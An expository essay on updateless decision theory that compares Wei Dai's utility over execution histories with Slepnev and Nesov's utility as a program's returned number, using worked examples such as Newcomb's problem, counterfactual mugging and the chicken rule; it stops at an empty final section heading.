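# Valuing a computation's output or its execution history in updateless decision theory

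## Programs, outputs and execution histories

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories of how an agent ought to choose. UDT models the world as one or more computer programs with the agent somewhere inside them, and the agent chooses so that those programs go as well as possible. Wei Dai proposed the idea on the forum LessWrong in 2009, and Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov developed new forms of it in 2010. Dai assigns value to a program's whole execution history, while Slepnev and Nesov assign it to a single number that the program outputs.

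The difference matters if, for example, two programs predict whether a man named Fred will accept a job offer, and both return 1, for yes. One uses a few statistics about people of Fred's age and trade. The other simulates Fred's mind in detail through a miserable week and reads off the decision at the end. If the simulation is detailed enough, it may contain somebody who is in pain. Should an agent choosing between the programs care which one it picks, given that both return 1?

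The worry about simulated people is older than UDT. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine trying to predict people accurately will tend towards simulating them, much as astronomers ended up tracking the planets moment by moment. A good enough model of a person, if asked, would say it was conscious for much the same reasons the person does. Yudkowsky added that a machine might run through millions or even trillions of hypotheses that are themselves people, each of whom dies when the evidence disconfirms it. The later article *Mindcrime introduction* stresses that all of this harm would occur inside the computation, whatever the machine did outwardly. Yudkowsky wanted a test that could certify a computation as definitely not a person, but admitted that he had no useful one.

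Suppose an agent believes that the simulated Fred suffers. Whether its preferences can reflect this belief depends on which features of a program they can refer to. A decision theorist does not have to settle whether Fred does suffer to study this narrower question.

### Two ways to add four numbers

A program is a list of instructions that takes a machine from one state to the next, where a state is whatever the machine has in memory. Some programs take an input and some take none. A program's output is the value it returns if it halts. Its execution history, or trace, is the step-by-step record of its states. A program without randomness has exactly one history for each input.

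Suppose two programs add up the numbers from 1 to 4. Each stores in memory a running total and the next number to add. One counts up and stops when the next number passes 4. The other counts down and stops at 0.

| Step | Counting up (total, next number) | Counting down (total, next number) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0, 4 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 7, 2 |
| 3 | 6, 4 | 9, 1 |
| 4 | 10, 5 | 10, 0 |
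| Output | 10 | 10 |

The two programs have the same output but different execution histories. The total is 7 at one point in the second history but never in the first. A third program consisting of the single instruction "return 10" would have the same output and almost no history.

The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* (online Source Academy edition) gives a similar pair of procedures for 4 + 5. The first counts the 4 down to 0, postponing an instruction to add 1 at each step, then carries out the four additions to get from 5 to 9. The second moves one unit across at each step, going from 4 and 5 to 3 and 6, 2 and 7, 1 and 8, and finally 0 and 9. The same chapter has two procedures for multiplying the numbers from 1 to n that are even more alike. Their execution histories differ even though they perform the same multiplications and produce the same partial products.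 One has to store a chain of postponed multiplications that grows with n, while the other never needs more than three numbers in memory.

Two programs are equivalent if they return the same output on every input, even if they compute it differently. The two adding programs take no input, so they are equivalent because both return 10. If a variable n replaced the 4, they would still be equivalent, because they would return the same output for every n.

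Equivalent programs compute the same function. In modern mathematics a function is a set of input-output pairs, so f and g are the same function if f(x) = g(x) for every x, as Abramsky (2017) explains in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*. An older idea, that a function was the rule for getting from x to f(x), dropped out of use. Logicians call a property extensional if it concerns only the pairs and intensional if it concerns something more, such as the rule. *Intensional Differences Between Programming Languages* (2025) traces the distinction to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star, two descriptions of the same planet.

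Abramsky makes the test precise. Let F be anything that takes a program and returns a value, such as "yes" or "no". F is extensional if F(P) = F(Q) whenever P and Q compute the same function. "Does it return an even number?" passes, since any program equivalent to the counting-up program gets the same answer. "Is its total ever 7?" fails, because the answer is no for one adding program and yes for the other. "Is its code shorter than twenty lines?" also fails, but because it depends on how somebody wrote the program, and two programs of different lengths might run in nearly the same way.

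Mathematicians agree on exactly when two functions are the same, but Abramsky reports that computer scientists have proposed hundreds of formal systems and notions of equivalence for processes, none of which has become standard. This will cause trouble for anyone who wants to value histories. But valuing outputs is not always possible either. An operating system does not exist to compute a function, and a program that never halts returns nothing, although it has an infinite history.

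### The agent as a subroutine

A subroutine is a program that another program calls to do part of its work, waiting for the returned value before continuing. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. The most immediate consequence of returning Y rather than some other string Z is that every program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y. Each of those programs then continues with Y, so one can trace the difference through the rest of its run.

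The adding programs make a small illustration. Let `add_up()` and `add_down()` stand for the two columns of the table, and let the world be this program:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return add_up()
    else:
        return add_down()
```

If the agent returns 1, the history of `world()` contains the totals 1, 3, 6 and 10. If it returns 2, the history contains 4, 7, 9 and 10. The agent's choice determines the history, but `world()` returns 10 in both cases. Replacing the adding programs with the two programs about Fred gives the choice described at the start.

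The program `world()` takes no input, so its code, which includes the agent's code, fixes what it does. *Controlling constant programs*, Nesov's 2010 post, addresses how the agent can still have something to decide. Nesov's answer depends on what the agent knows. The output may follow from the code, but the agent has not worked it out and often cannot. The one kind of statement the agent can make true at will is a statement about its own decision, such as "`agent()` returns 1". By deciding, it makes one of these true, along with everything that follows from it about the world. Slepnev had described the same arrangement earlier that year in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, where a subprogram tries to "control" (the scare quotes are Slepnev's) the output of the bigger program that contains it. The result is determined, and the agent's deliberation is one of the steps that produce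 it.

The agent also influences programs that never call it. Dai considers a subroutine S′ that always returns the same output as S on the same input. If S returns Y, then so does S′, and any program that relies on S′ will run accordingly. In Nesov's version, somebody predicts the agent using a program `agent2()`, which need resemble the agent only in its output. This influence lets UDT deal with puzzles about predictors, such as Newcomb's problem. However, the agent determines only what S′ returns, and S′ may compute that output by steps quite unlike the agent's own.

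One reader of Slepnev's post pointed out that programs with the same output may not be interchangeable for Slepnev's agent. The agent reasons by proving theorems about source code, and with finite resources it may be able to prove something about one program that it cannot prove about an equivalent one.

This is also why Dai treats computations as mathematical objects rather than as events in a physical machine. Suppose S′ is running on a distant computer that no signal from the agent can reach. If a program were just a physical event, the agent's choice could make no difference there. But S and S′ are related in the way that 7 + 5 and 5 + 7 are, and that relation holds whether or not anyone computes them, and wherever they do. A program in this sense has an execution history even if no machine ever runs it.

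Dai suggests viewing the physical universe as one more program that runs S somewhere inside it, or, if no program could compute the universe, as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. An agent that cares about the physical world would then have preferences about how that program runs. Dai lists translating human wishes into such preferences as an open problem. It is a large one, since people's wishes are not statements about execution histories. The examples that follow avoid it by using programs small enough for the translation to be obvious.

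### Utility, and choosing without updating

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Utility theory leaves open whether an outcome is a program's output, its execution history, or something about a whole collection of programs. An agent can prefer one thing to another only if they differ in something its utility function takes as input. Dai chose execution histories. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) represents his utility function as a function U from sequences of execution histories, one per program, to real numbers.

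An agent that is unsure what will follow from its choice needs expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studying gives an 80% chance of passing, and that passing after studying has utility 9 and failing after studying has utility 1. The expected utility of studying is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. If the expected utility of not studying is 4.4, the student should study. In UDT, the agent is often uncertain because it has not done the mathematics, so it may have a program's full code and still be unsure how the program will run.

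"Updateless" means that the agent does not revise its probabilities in response to what it observes. An ordinary agent rules out the possibilities that conflict with an observation, raises the probabilities of the rest, and then picks the best action. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the theory, a UDT agent instead follows the policy (the complete plan of what to do on each possible observation) that has the highest expected utility under its prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything.

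Dai's example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin for an agent that has $100. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this compares ending with $0 to ending with $100, and refuses to pay. A UDT agent pays, because it still gives the tails case its original weight. Paying leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

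In Slepnev's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), the agent has a set of weights on possible universes that never change. Universes that its present decision cannot affect add the same amount to every option, so they drop out of the comparison without the agent having to rule them out. A UDT agent's preferences therefore cover programs whose runs it will never observe. The paying agent gives up $100 for the sake of a tails case that it knows did not happen to it, so its utility function has to apply directly to the programs rather than score its own experiences.

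### Three concerns

Any proposal about what that utility function should apply to has to handle different kinds of preferences, and three of them are useful tests. The first is a concern about simulated suffering, as in the case of Fred. This seems to be a concern about histories, since the two predictions were the same and only the steps differed. But that reading makes a substantial claim about minds, and a philosopher who thinks that suffering lies in a computation's output will reject it.

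Some preferences are only about results. Someone who wants to know the sum of the numbers from 1 to 4 wants the answer 10 and has no reason to favour a program that counts up over one that counts down. Such a preference passes Abramsky's test, because someone who holds it doesn't care if a program is replaced with an equivalent one.

Finally, an agent may care how a result came about, even when nobody suffers along the way. Suppose two programs each simulate a trial and return "guilty". One goes through the evidence piece by piece, while the other ignores it and takes its verdict from the last digit of the case number. Neither simulation is detailed enough for the defendant in it to feel anything. A person who cares about justice could still prefer the first program.

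## Utility over execution histories: Wei Dai's UDT1

An agent can have all three kinds of preference if its utility function takes whole execution histories as input, because a history contains the program's steps and its output, if there is one. Wei Dai set up the theory this way from the start. *Timeline of decision theory* dates *Towards a New Decision Theory* to 13 August 2009 and notes that the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai later revised the theory and called this first version UDT1.

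### The algorithm

Dai's agent is a decision algorithm with source code S. Its designer gives it a list of programs ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ that it cares about and a utility function U. U maps a list of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, one for each program, to a number.

The agent receives an input string X and has to return an output string Y. It goes through the possible outputs one at a time. For each Y, it looks inside the programs and considers how they would run if S returned Y on input X. Usually it cannot be certain, so it forms a probability distribution P_Y over lists of histories and uses it to calculate an expected utility:

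EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

The agent returns Y*, Dai's label for the Y with the highest total. Dai has the agent try every string only for simplicity, and a real agent would need a cleverer method.

`world()` counts up if the agent returns 1 and down if it returns 2. Suppose the agent wants the running total never to be 7, so U is 1 for a history without a 7 and 0 for a history with one. The agent has not traced the code, but it thinks there is a 5% chance that counting up passes through 7 and a 90% chance that counting down does. Returning 1 then has an expected utility of 0.95 and returning 2 has 0.10, so the agent returns 1. If the agent instead objects to a simulated Fred's pain, the same calculation will lead it to avoid the detailed simulation.

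The probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", whose workings Dai leaves open. In 2009, nobody knew how to assign probabilities to arithmetic that an agent hasn't done, or whether the agent should average over them as it would over coin tosses. Dai called expected utility a "temporary placeholder" until the second question was settled. In a March 2026 comment, Dai quoted this note and wrote that, to Dai's knowledge, the problem was still open.

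In McAllister's restatement of the theory, each program Pi has a set of histories that it might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know, and U assigns a real number to every combination of one history from each set. The mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs would run as in combination E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. A program without randomness has only one true history once the agent has chosen, so most of the histories in these sets will never occur, but U must still assign values to combinations that include them. McAllister adds that M doesn't need the programs' source code, as long as it has enough information about them to form probabilities.

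### A program that returns nothing

Dai's first worked example is counterfactual mugging, which Nesov had introduced in March 2009. Slightly condensed, the program is:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
```

The subroutine `predict` uses the agent's code to compute what the agent would do on hearing "heads". Dai gives the heads run and the tails run a weight of one half each and sets utility equal to the final balance in dollars. With a perfect predictor, the program gives the same averages as before, 5,050 for paying and 100 for refusing.

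If the predictor is fallible, Dai says only that paying has to make it more likely, "by a sufficiently large margin", that the predictor expects payment. The margin follows from the program. Let q be the probability that the predictor expects payment if the agent would pay, and r the probability that it expects payment if the agent would refuse. Then:

- Paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000q) = 50 + 5,000q.
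- Refusing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000r) = 100 + 5,000r.

The agent should pay if q is more than one percentage point higher than r, so a predictor that is barely better than guessing is enough to justify paying.

This program has no return statement. It sets a variable, sometimes changes it, and stops. The agent's utility depends only on the variable's final value, so it uses little of the execution history. It would be easy to have the program return the balance, but it is harder to say whether a returned number can always replace the execution history.

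U could also depend on more than the balance. The tails run includes every step of `predict`, so if the predictor simulates the agent in detail, that simulation is part of the history. An agent that disliked being simulated this way could assign the run a lower utility. It would still pay, because the predictor simulates it and the same penalty applies whichever answer it gives.

The program in Dai's second example also returns nothing. It draws ten balls, five red and five white, from an urn, and before each draw it calls the agent, S, to get a probability that the ball is red. After the draw, it adds the logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour that came up to a running score. S's input is the list of colours so far. UDT1 never updates on this list, but it gives the same answers as an agent that does. For example, suppose the input is "one red ball". Half of the orders start with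 a white ball, and in those orders the program never calls S with this input, so S's answer to it cannot affect the score. In the other half, the second ball is red 4 times out of 9, and the average score is highest if S answers 4/9.

### Choosing a whole policy

UDT1 optimises its output for one input at a time. Dai had assumed that this would produce the best overall strategy, but found an apparent counterexample and revised the theory in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* in February 2010. In the example, a predictor tells an agent that it is one of two copies, numbered 1 and 2, and tells each copy its own number. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, they get nothing.

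Copy 1 runs UDT1 on the input "1". Whether it should return A depends on what S returns on the input "2", which it can't work out from the problem. If its mathematical intuition assigns A and B equal probability, its two options are worth the same. Copy 2 is in the same position. If both break the tie alphabetically, both return A and get nothing.

One could build a UDT1 agent whose mathematical intuition happened to be right, for instance one that was certain that copy 2 would return B. When a commenter constructed such an intuition, Nesov called it cheating, because it assumed the answer it was supposed to help find. The commenter replied that a few reasonable conditions, including that the intuition be certain and accurate, leave only intuitions with which the agent wins this game. Nesov rejected the condition of certainty because the game has two equally good ways to win and nothing in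 the problem favours either, so the intuition should be uncertain which will occur.

Dai's revision, UDT1.1, avoids the difficulty by having the agent choose a mapping from inputs to outputs before it uses its input. The agent considers all the mappings it might implement and finds the one, f*, under which the programs would run best. It then returns f*(X), where X is its input. In McAllister's notation, M(X, Y, E) becomes M(f, E), the probability of the combination E if the agent implements the mapping f. In the copying problem, two of the four possible mappings earn each copy $10, so there is still a tie. Both copies break it in the same way because they do the same calculation, which doesn't involve their numbers. One copy then returns A and the other returns B.

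*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the same kind of failure. An agent has to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and has it choose again. Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. Suppose UDT1 assigns probability p to its other choice being red, whatever it does now. Pressing red is then worth 5p and pressing green is worth 10(1 − p), so it presses red if p is above two thirds. UDT1.1 compares whole policies and presses green both times.

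UDT1.1 has the same utility function as UDT1 and differs only in what the agent chooses. Demski and his coauthors define both versions without mentioning programs or histories. In their definitions, utility is a random variable u, and the agent maximises its expected value under the prior, given an action or a policy. This is compatible with Dai's formulation, because a random variable can depend on the steps of a computation as well as on its result. But it doesn't require utility to be defined over histories, and a reader who knew UDT only in this form might not realise that there was a choice between valuing outputs and valuing histories.

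### Preferences that split, and preferences that don't

An agent may not know which program corresponds to its own universe, so it needs preferences about all the candidates. Dai distinguishes two cases. If what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its preferences are separable, and they split into a weight for each program and a utility function for each program's histories:

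U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …

The weights act like a probability distribution over programs. They differ from the probabilities supplied by the mathematical intuition, which are about how a program would run. The weights are part of U, so one can treat them as a measure of how much the agent cares about each program.

Dai had a similar idea two years earlier, in emails reposted as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In one of them, Dai describes an uploaded mind whose captor rolls a fair ten-sided die. The captor will support the prisoner's family if the prisoner correctly guesses whether the die came up 0. If it did, the captor first makes 90 duplicates of the prisoner, and all 91 have to give the same answer. There is one universe for each outcome, so 91 of the 100 versions of the prisoner are in the universe where the die came up 0. Dai would still guess that it did not,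 because the captor would then support the family in nine universes rather than one. The weights that matter are those of the outcomes one cares about, and Dai concluded that they can be subjective.

Non-separable preferences don't split in this way. Suppose an agent receives chocolate in two programs. If it cares about the total, its preferences are separable, with equal weights on the two programs. If it cares about the product of the two amounts, an extra bar in one program is worth more the more chocolate it gets in the other, and nothing if it gets none there. Given a choice between 4 bars in each program and 9 bars in one with 1 in the other, an agent that cares about the total would choose 9 and 1 (10 against 8), while an agent that cares about the product would choose 4 and 4 (16 against 9).

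This example alone is not conclusive, because an agent that added up the logarithms of the two amounts would also choose the even split, and its preferences would be separable. The two kinds of agent can choose differently when they are uncertain how the programs run. Suppose one option gives 1 bar in both programs or 3 bars in both, with equal probability, and another gives 1 bar in one program and 3 in the other, with either arrangement equally likely. Each program has an even chance of 1 or 3 bars under both options, so any agent with separable preferences is indifferent between them. An agent that cares about the product values the first option at (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the second at 3, a preference that no weighted sum of utilities for the individual programs can reproduce.

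Some ordinary wishes have the same structure as the artificial chocolate case. For example, someone might want humanity to survive in at least one of the programs and care much less about whether it also survives in a second.

### The case for histories, and Nesov's objection

The best argument for Dai's choice is that a utility function over execution histories can represent many kinds of preferences. U can depend on simulated suffering, on a program's results, and on how the program produced them. It can apply to an operating system that never halts, and it can compare what happens in different programs. A designer who is unsure what people value would therefore have reason to start with this form.

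The same generality makes this approach uninformative. In January 2010, in a discussion of how to merge different people's preferences, Dai wrote that an ordering on lists of execution histories seemed able to represent any conceivable preference, except preferences about universes that no program can compute. He added that it also appeared "rather useless for answering the question of how preferences should be merged". The fact that Alice and Bob each rank the same histories doesn't determine which ranking would be a fair compromise.

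Nesov agreed that it was not very helpful, and also doubted that histories were the right objects. Nesov distinguished an agent's preference from its strategy and from its whole algorithm. A designer ultimately wants the algorithm, but has to understand the preference well enough to know that the algorithm is based on it. Histories of the universe might help explain what a preference means, but Nesov considered them "problematic in principle" because we don't know the true laws of the universe and never will with certainty. That makes it unclear which histories we should rank.

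Dai replied that the utility function covers the histories of many programs, so nobody has to pick out the true laws first. If the multiverse is the execution of all possible programs, there is no uncertainty about its laws, only about which of the programs we are in, which Dai thought was a problem "we already have a handle on". Dai added that the utility function would have to be compressed somehow, since a full table of utilities would be infinite. Nesov did not think that positing such a multiverse directly was a meaningful way to proceed.

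Dai's reply answers the objection as Nesov stated it, at least for computable universes, because whatever the laws turn out to be, some program on the list follows them. However, translating human wishes into preferences about programs was already an open problem, and covering all programs makes U much harder to specify. A person who wants Fred not to suffer has in mind a man in a world with familiar physics. To apply that wish to every program, U would have to identify Fred, or people like him, in histories whose states look nothing like atoms or brains.

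### Mathematics without execution

Dai intended the theory to cover more than programs. The third example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* uses the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, the proposal that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent that took this seriously would need preferences over all mathematical structures. Dai suggests representing these preferences as an ordering or a utility function over conjunctions of sentences in a formal set theory, in which mathematicians can state almost all of their results.

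Execution histories are a special case of this. "After two steps, the counting-up program has a total of 3" is a mathematical statement, so a list of histories corresponds to a long conjunction of such statements. But many structures, such as the whole numbers and the Euclidean plane, don't move from one state to another, so they have neither an execution history nor an output. Preferences about them would have to concern which statements are true of them. The agent can influence only the parts of mathematics that depend logically on what S returns, and it can do so on purpose only where it can reason about that dependence.

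Dai recommends this as the default setting for a general decision theory, because we can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist, or that we care about some of them whether or not they exist physically. One of the 2007 emails had already warned that an AI built on the assumption that everything is computable might be "forever stuck with the idea that non-computable phenomenon can't exist", whatever evidence it observed.

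### Dai's later work

UDT1.1 and Dai's next version, UDT2, both kept utility over execution histories. UDT2 was motivated by a problem with computing time. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. An email from April 2010 describes a variant in which the predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and fills the closed box only if the simulated agent decides within that time to take that box alone. The real agent has 10^200 steps available. If it uses more than 10^100 of them to decide, it loses the million even if it takes only the closed box.

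Dai concluded that many properties of the agent's computation besides its final output might affect the environment. An agent would therefore have to consider its own execution history, even if it only wanted money. In UDT2, which Dai described in January 2011, the agent chooses a program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. As before, it picks the program with the highest expected utility according to its mathematical intuition. Dai introduced the reposted email by saying that UDT2 was not a very satisfying solution.

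In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai doubts that UDT is on the right track and says that he has mostly stopped working on decision theory. He still treats what the utility function applies to as a defining feature of UDT, and names a problem that follows from it. UDT assumes, through the "type signature of its utility function" (the kinds of input and output the function has), that the agent has no indexical values. These are values that refer to oneself, such as wanting this copy of me, rather than another, to get the chocolate.

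A list of histories can describe everything that happens to copy 1 and copy 2, but not which of them I am. U could favour copy 1, but copy 2 runs the same algorithm with the same U, so it would also favour copy 1. U therefore can't express indexical values, such as each copy caring more about itself. This has an advantage, because such values are unstable. An agent that knew it was about to be copied might prefer that the two not compete, and would have a reason to remove its indexical values in advance. Humans do seem to have indexical values, though, and Dai lists what to do about that among the problems that, as far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved.

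## Utility as the number a program returns: Slepnev and Nesov

In Slepnev's model of UDT, the agent's utility is the number a program returns, so there is no separate utility function. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* names this program `world()`. It takes no arguments and calls `agent()` somewhere in its code. The agent can read the source code of both programs and tries to make the number as large as possible. In the email that became the post, Slepnev had named the program `utility()`.

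### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem like this, with `box1` for the $1,000 and `box2` for the closed box:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

An agent that returns 1 takes only the closed box, and one that returns 2 takes both. The line that sets `box2` acts as the predictor, and the last line carries out the agent's actual choice. Both lines call the same code, so the prediction is always right.

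The agent looks for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns a, then `world()` returns u". Nesov calls each such statement that the agent proves a moral argument. When the search ends, the agent picks the moral argument with the largest u and returns its a.

Two moral arguments are easy to prove here. If `agent()` returns 1, then `box2` is 1,000,000, the last line adds nothing, and `world()` returns 1,000,000. If `agent()` returns 2, then `box2` is 0, the last line adds 1,000, and `world()` returns 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1.

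One commenter asked why the agent needs proofs when it could replace every call to `agent()` with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and compare the results. Slepnev admitted that this works about as well if the calls are easy to find, but they may not be. For example, the predictor might run Nesov's `agent2()` instead. An agent that substitutes only for the visible call to `agent()` then treats `box2` as fixed and calculates that taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. An agent that searches for proofs can prove that the two programs return the same value, and then derive 1,000,000 and 1,000 as before.

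The agent returns only one value, so one of its two moral arguments has a false premise. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since the agent returns 1, it is true that if it returns 2, `world()` returns a billion. What stops the agent from proving this and taking both boxes?

Slepnev answers that the agent would make the premise true by acting on it. Suppose the agent proved that returning 2 yields a billion, and this was the largest number it found. It would return 2, and `world()` would return 1,000. The agent's axioms would then prove a false statement about a short computation, which consistent axioms of arithmetic cannot do. So if the axioms are consistent, the moral argument the agent acts on is always correct.

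Another commenter noticed that this guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. Suppose the search finds that returning 1 yields 5 and that returning 2 yields 1,000. The agent returns 2 and does get 1,000, but Slepnev's argument doesn't show that it would have got 5 by returning 1.

The commenter extended this to agents that use probabilities, as Dai's does. Consider a world that returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and otherwise 5. The agent assigns a probability of 99% to "if I return 1, I get 1" and 99% to "if I return 2, I get 5", so it returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first only because its premise is false, yet the agent made the wrong choice. Dai had left open how the mathematical intuition works, and this example shows that rewarding it for assigning high probabilities to true statements is not enough. Slepnev concluded that the difference between truth and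 provability might be central to decision theory.

### The chicken rule

Slepnev was dissatisfied with the limit on the length of proofs, which *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) calls a "magic constant" that nothing in the world program determines. But an agent that searches without a limit may find a silly moral argument before the serious one, and stop there. Acting on the silly argument can make it true, because the agent then never takes the action to which the argument assigns the wrong utility.

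Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this could happen in a world that returns 5 for one action and 10 for the other. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P", it can prove P itself. Suppose that the agent knows the order in which it searches, and knows that it would find a proof that taking the 10 yields 0, if there were one, before it found a proof of the correct value. It can then reason as follows:

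- Suppose there is a proof that I take the 5.
- Then there is a proof that I don't take the 10, and therefore a proof that taking the 10 yields 0.
- I would find that proof, compare 0 with 5, and take the 5.

The agent has now proved that if there is a proof that it takes the 5, then it takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that it takes the 5, and it then takes the 5. Decision theorists call this the 5-and-10 problem.

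Slepnev's 2011 model, which he worked out with Nesov, avoids it. The world program U and the agent A can both call a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program ever halts. The agent uses the oracle only to ask whether a statement has a proof in some formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A program that goes through all possible proofs in search of a particular one will halt only if that proof exists, so the oracle can answer the question. The agent then follows three steps:

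1. If S proves that A does not return some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a number u such that S proves "if A returns a, then U returns u". If there is no such proof for some action, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Return the action with the largest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev describes as playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had worked it out that April as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

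Slepnev uses two lemmas to prove that this agent solves Newcomb's problem. Lemma 1 is that S proves both of the moral arguments found earlier, that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and that returning 2 yields 1,000. The proof uses only the source code of U, not that of A.

According to Lemma 2, S proves no other values for either action. If S also proved that returning 1 yields 42, then by Lemma 1 it would prove that A does not return 1. The chicken rule would then make A return 1, so S would have proved something false. This can't happen if S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. The agent therefore finds only the two correct values and returns 1.

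S cannot prove Lemma 2, because that would require proving its own soundness. Someone who trusts S can therefore work out what the agent will do, but the agent cannot, and this ignorance keeps the alternatives open to it.

Lemma 1 is easy to prove because U uses only the agent's answer, so a proof can treat `A()` as an unknown and work through what U does with each possible value. A commenter wondered whether this could define what makes a moral argument serious. Slepnev replied that the agent may not receive U's code neatly divided into the agent and everything else.

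Benson-Tilsen found that simple agents of this kind have little alternative to the chicken rule. For each action, an agent that searches in a known order records either the correct utility or the first number on its list. The only order that guarantees the best result in every case starts with the highest possible utility, and it works like the chicken rule. If the agent proved that it would not take some action, it would record the highest utility for that action and then have to choose an action with a false record of this kind, which a sound system rules out. Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unappealing, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code.

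### From world to preference

In the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post, Nesov argued that `world()` really describes how to compute utility, not what can happen, and that the computation is a single fixed program the agent controls from the inside. Nesov called this a prototype of the notion of preference.

Nesov (2010), in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, extends this to outcomes that no program returns. (Ambient control is Nesov's term for an agent's influence on anything that depends logically on its decision, wherever it is.) Nesov starts with a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and adds two separately defined symbols, A for the actual action and O for the actual outcome. A's definition comes from the agent's program, and O's could come from a world program. The agent only proves things about O and never runs the world program to find it, so any set of axioms that defines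 O would do just as well. O could therefore be an infinite set or some other mathematical object.

The agent uses outcomes only to rank its moral arguments, so Nesov replaces O with a utility symbol U and calls the definition of U the agent's preference. A program that returns a number is one such definition. Once the agent has proved enough moral arguments, they and the definition of A together determine the value of U, and the original definition of U becomes redundant. Nesov sees deciding as rewriting the definition of utility into one that shows how utility depends on the action.

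Nesov had previously assumed, as Dai did, that preferences could be stated in terms of how programs behave. For mathematics in general, Dai proposed an agent that ranks conjunctions of mathematical statements, whereas Nesov's agent maximises a single quantity, however strange its definition. One critic expected preferences about abstract objects to bring all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics into ethics. Nesov had hoped to avoid this by sticking to programs, but came to think that the harder version of the problem was unavoidable.

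### Why the agent must not know the number

Nesov argues that finding out the number would ruin the agent's reasoning, even if the number is all it cares about. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, the agent knows before deciding that it will return 1. It can then prove that if it returns 2, `world()` returns 2,000,000, because a false premise implies anything. It would act on this proof and return 2, contradicting what it knew.

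Knowing the utility causes the same problem, with one more step in the proof. Suppose the agent knows that `world()` returns 1,000,000. It can also prove that if it returns 2, `world()` returns 1,000. So if it returns 2, `world()` returns both numbers, and this contradiction implies anything, including that `world()` returns 2,000,000. The agent would again return 2. A consistent agent with enough time to draw these conclusions therefore cannot start with such knowledge.

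Nesov discusses this under the heading "Sense and denotation", Frege's terms for a description's meaning and the thing it refers to. The program `world()` and the numeral 1,000,000 denote the same number, but only the program is useful for deciding, because it connects the number to the agent's choice.

In the 2010 thread, the reader who noticed that Slepnev's agent can treat equivalent programs differently thought that preference might be about the function those programs compute rather than about any one program. Nesov disagreed, arguing that a program with no inputs defines a single constant, and that what matters is how it defines that constant and "not at all what that constant is". Suppose somebody replaced `world()` with the single instruction "return 1000000". Given that the agent returns 1, the two programs are equivalent, but with the replacement the agent would prove that both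 actions yield a million and would have no reason to prefer either.

This agent does not care about the steps of a computation, although one could read Nesov's reply as saying that it does. The steps affect which moral arguments the agent can prove, but it compares only the numbers in those arguments. With the two adding programs, it can prove that `world()` returns 10 either way, so a concern about whether the running total is ever 7 does not affect the comparison. Two predictions of Fred's decision also tie if they lead to the same returned number, whatever happens to Fred in the process.

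A limit on proof length can make the agent seem to care about a program's steps as well as its output. Suppose the program for counting down is so convoluted that the agent cannot prove what the program returns before its search ends. The agent's only moral argument is for counting up, so it returns 1. With more time to search, it would lose its apparent dislike of the convoluted program's steps. If its designer did object to the number 7, they would have to write a different `world()` that tracks the running total and returns a lower number when the total reaches 7.

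### Why a returned number might be enough

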